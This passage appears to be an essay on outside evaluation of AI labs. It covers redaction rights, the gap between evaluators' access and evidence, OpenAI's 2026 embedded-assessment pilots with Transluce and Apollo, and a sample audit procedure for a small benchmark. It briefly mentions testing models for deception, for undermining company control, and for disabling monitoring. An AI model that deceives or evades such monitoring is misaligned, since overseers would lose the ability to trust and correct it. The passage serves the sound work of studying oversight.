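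A company with a right of approval can stop a report altogether, while one with a right to redact can only remove parts of it, including the evidence behind a conclusion. How much it can remove depends largely on what counts as confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information relevant to a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property.

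Evaluators may also hold back even when the company doesn't order them to. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two evaluators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged that some of their writing and redaction choices reflected a worry that companies might stop inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents. A contract that guarantees editorial control doesn't remove this worry, because the company still decides whom to invite next time.

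### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure that outside evaluators' access leads to useful results. The Hugging Face investigation shows why the title's distinction matters. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they could truthfully have said they had access to OpenAI's records, but they would have worked from a less complete set.

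Complete records are useful only if someone has time to read them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Readers therefore need to know which records the evaluators received and how many of them a person checked.

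It also helps if the evaluators start from a specific claim. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer makes a safety claim, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify it and report publicly on the result. For example, a developer might claim that none of its agents tried to disable monitoring during internal use. A single log could disprove this, but to confirm it the evaluators would need enough logs, drawn in a way the developer can't influence.

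Companies have also asked for time to respond before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include a period for fixing the problems they find. Waiting makes sense when attackers could exploit a security flaw, but the case for delaying a correction to a misleading score is weak.

### The terms of the OpenAI pilots

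On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says assessors get some of the resources its own researchers have, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which Transluce's staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. They can read transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the unedited reasoning of a few models. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part.

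Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found serious deception in one of those models, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn about it from the unredacted report, but the public wouldn't.

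In return, Transluce can say publicly whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected the work. These details are almost as important as the findings, because "We found no deception" is strong evidence if the evaluators saw everything they asked for, but much weaker if OpenAI refused them the logs where deception was most likely.

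Several critics said the pilots fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that Apollo can speak freely only with pre-approved employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

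Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but agrees with critics that they don't meet Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The critics are right about the promise, but pilots with narrower access can still produce useful evidence if the reports describe the limits.

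### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people work at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and calls this "meta-transparency".

The limits led to a public dispute in early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, says that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of not giving the access it had committed to. According to Meinke, OpenAI had interpreted the entire evaluation as covering one part of one model's training. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach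 a conclusion.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks continued. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

Both accounts could be partly true, since access to one very large training run is substantial but can't cover everything Apollo wants to investigate. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't judge how restrictive the limits are. A list like the one Transluce plans to publish would help settle this.

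The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes. The Code's glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so a company and an evaluator can still disagree about whether a request meets that standard.

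### A minimum release for a small organisation

A small organisation can publish much more than a total without embedded evaluators or a large budget. Suppose the company behind the invented benchmark has three employees and wants to keep using its 500 questions for years. It runs every model itself, so it can safely publish item scores. With the score of 72%, it could publish:

- **The set-up:** the exact model version and date, the general instructions, the settings, the harness, the grader's code, and how many complete runs the company made
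- **A table of all 500 items:** for each one, its number, category, reading passage number if it has one, score, whether the grader found an answer, and a digest of the log
- **Ten example questions:** items written in the same way but never used in the test, with the model's complete logs and grades
- **An audit:** an outside reader's findings from a random sample of the logs
- **A list of omissions:** what the company withheld and why, and whether it removed anything from the audit

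The table would take about 50 kilobytes per model. Readers could use it to compare models item by item, correct for questions that share a passage, and see how many zeros came from missing "Answer:" lines. The company should publish it before anyone draws the sample, so that the digests would reveal any later change to the logs.

The reader should sample logs scored 0 and logs scored 1 separately, because undeserved 0s make the overall score too low and undeserved 1s make it too high. A simple random sample of 59 logs would contain only about 17 scored 0, so the reader instead draws 59 of the 140 logs scored 0 and 59 of the 360 scored 1. At five minutes per log, reading all 118 takes about ten hours.

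If the reader finds no faults, at most 5 of the 140 zeros and 16 of the 360 ones are likely to be undeserved, each with 95% confidence. These limits allow for the fact that the reader has checked a large share of each group. The correctly graded score should therefore be between:

(360 − 16) / 500 = 68.8% and (360 + 5) / 500 = 73.0%

This range covers only grading errors, so the company should also publish the usual confidence interval for the choice of questions.

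On this benchmark, the reader would probably find more undeserved zeros like the one on item 137. If 6 of the 59 are undeserved, roughly 14 of the 140 probably are, and the score should be closer to 75%. The company still has every response, so it should correct the rule and regrade all 500 instead of relying on that estimate.

The reader has to see the questions, so the company could provide the logs on its own computer and ask the reader to promise not to share them. The reader should decide what the audit says, and the company should be able to remove only text that would reveal a question. If the company can't afford to pay someone, it could trade ten hours of reading with another small benchmark maker. If it can't find a reader, it can still publish everything else and keep the logs, and somebody can use the digests to audit them later.
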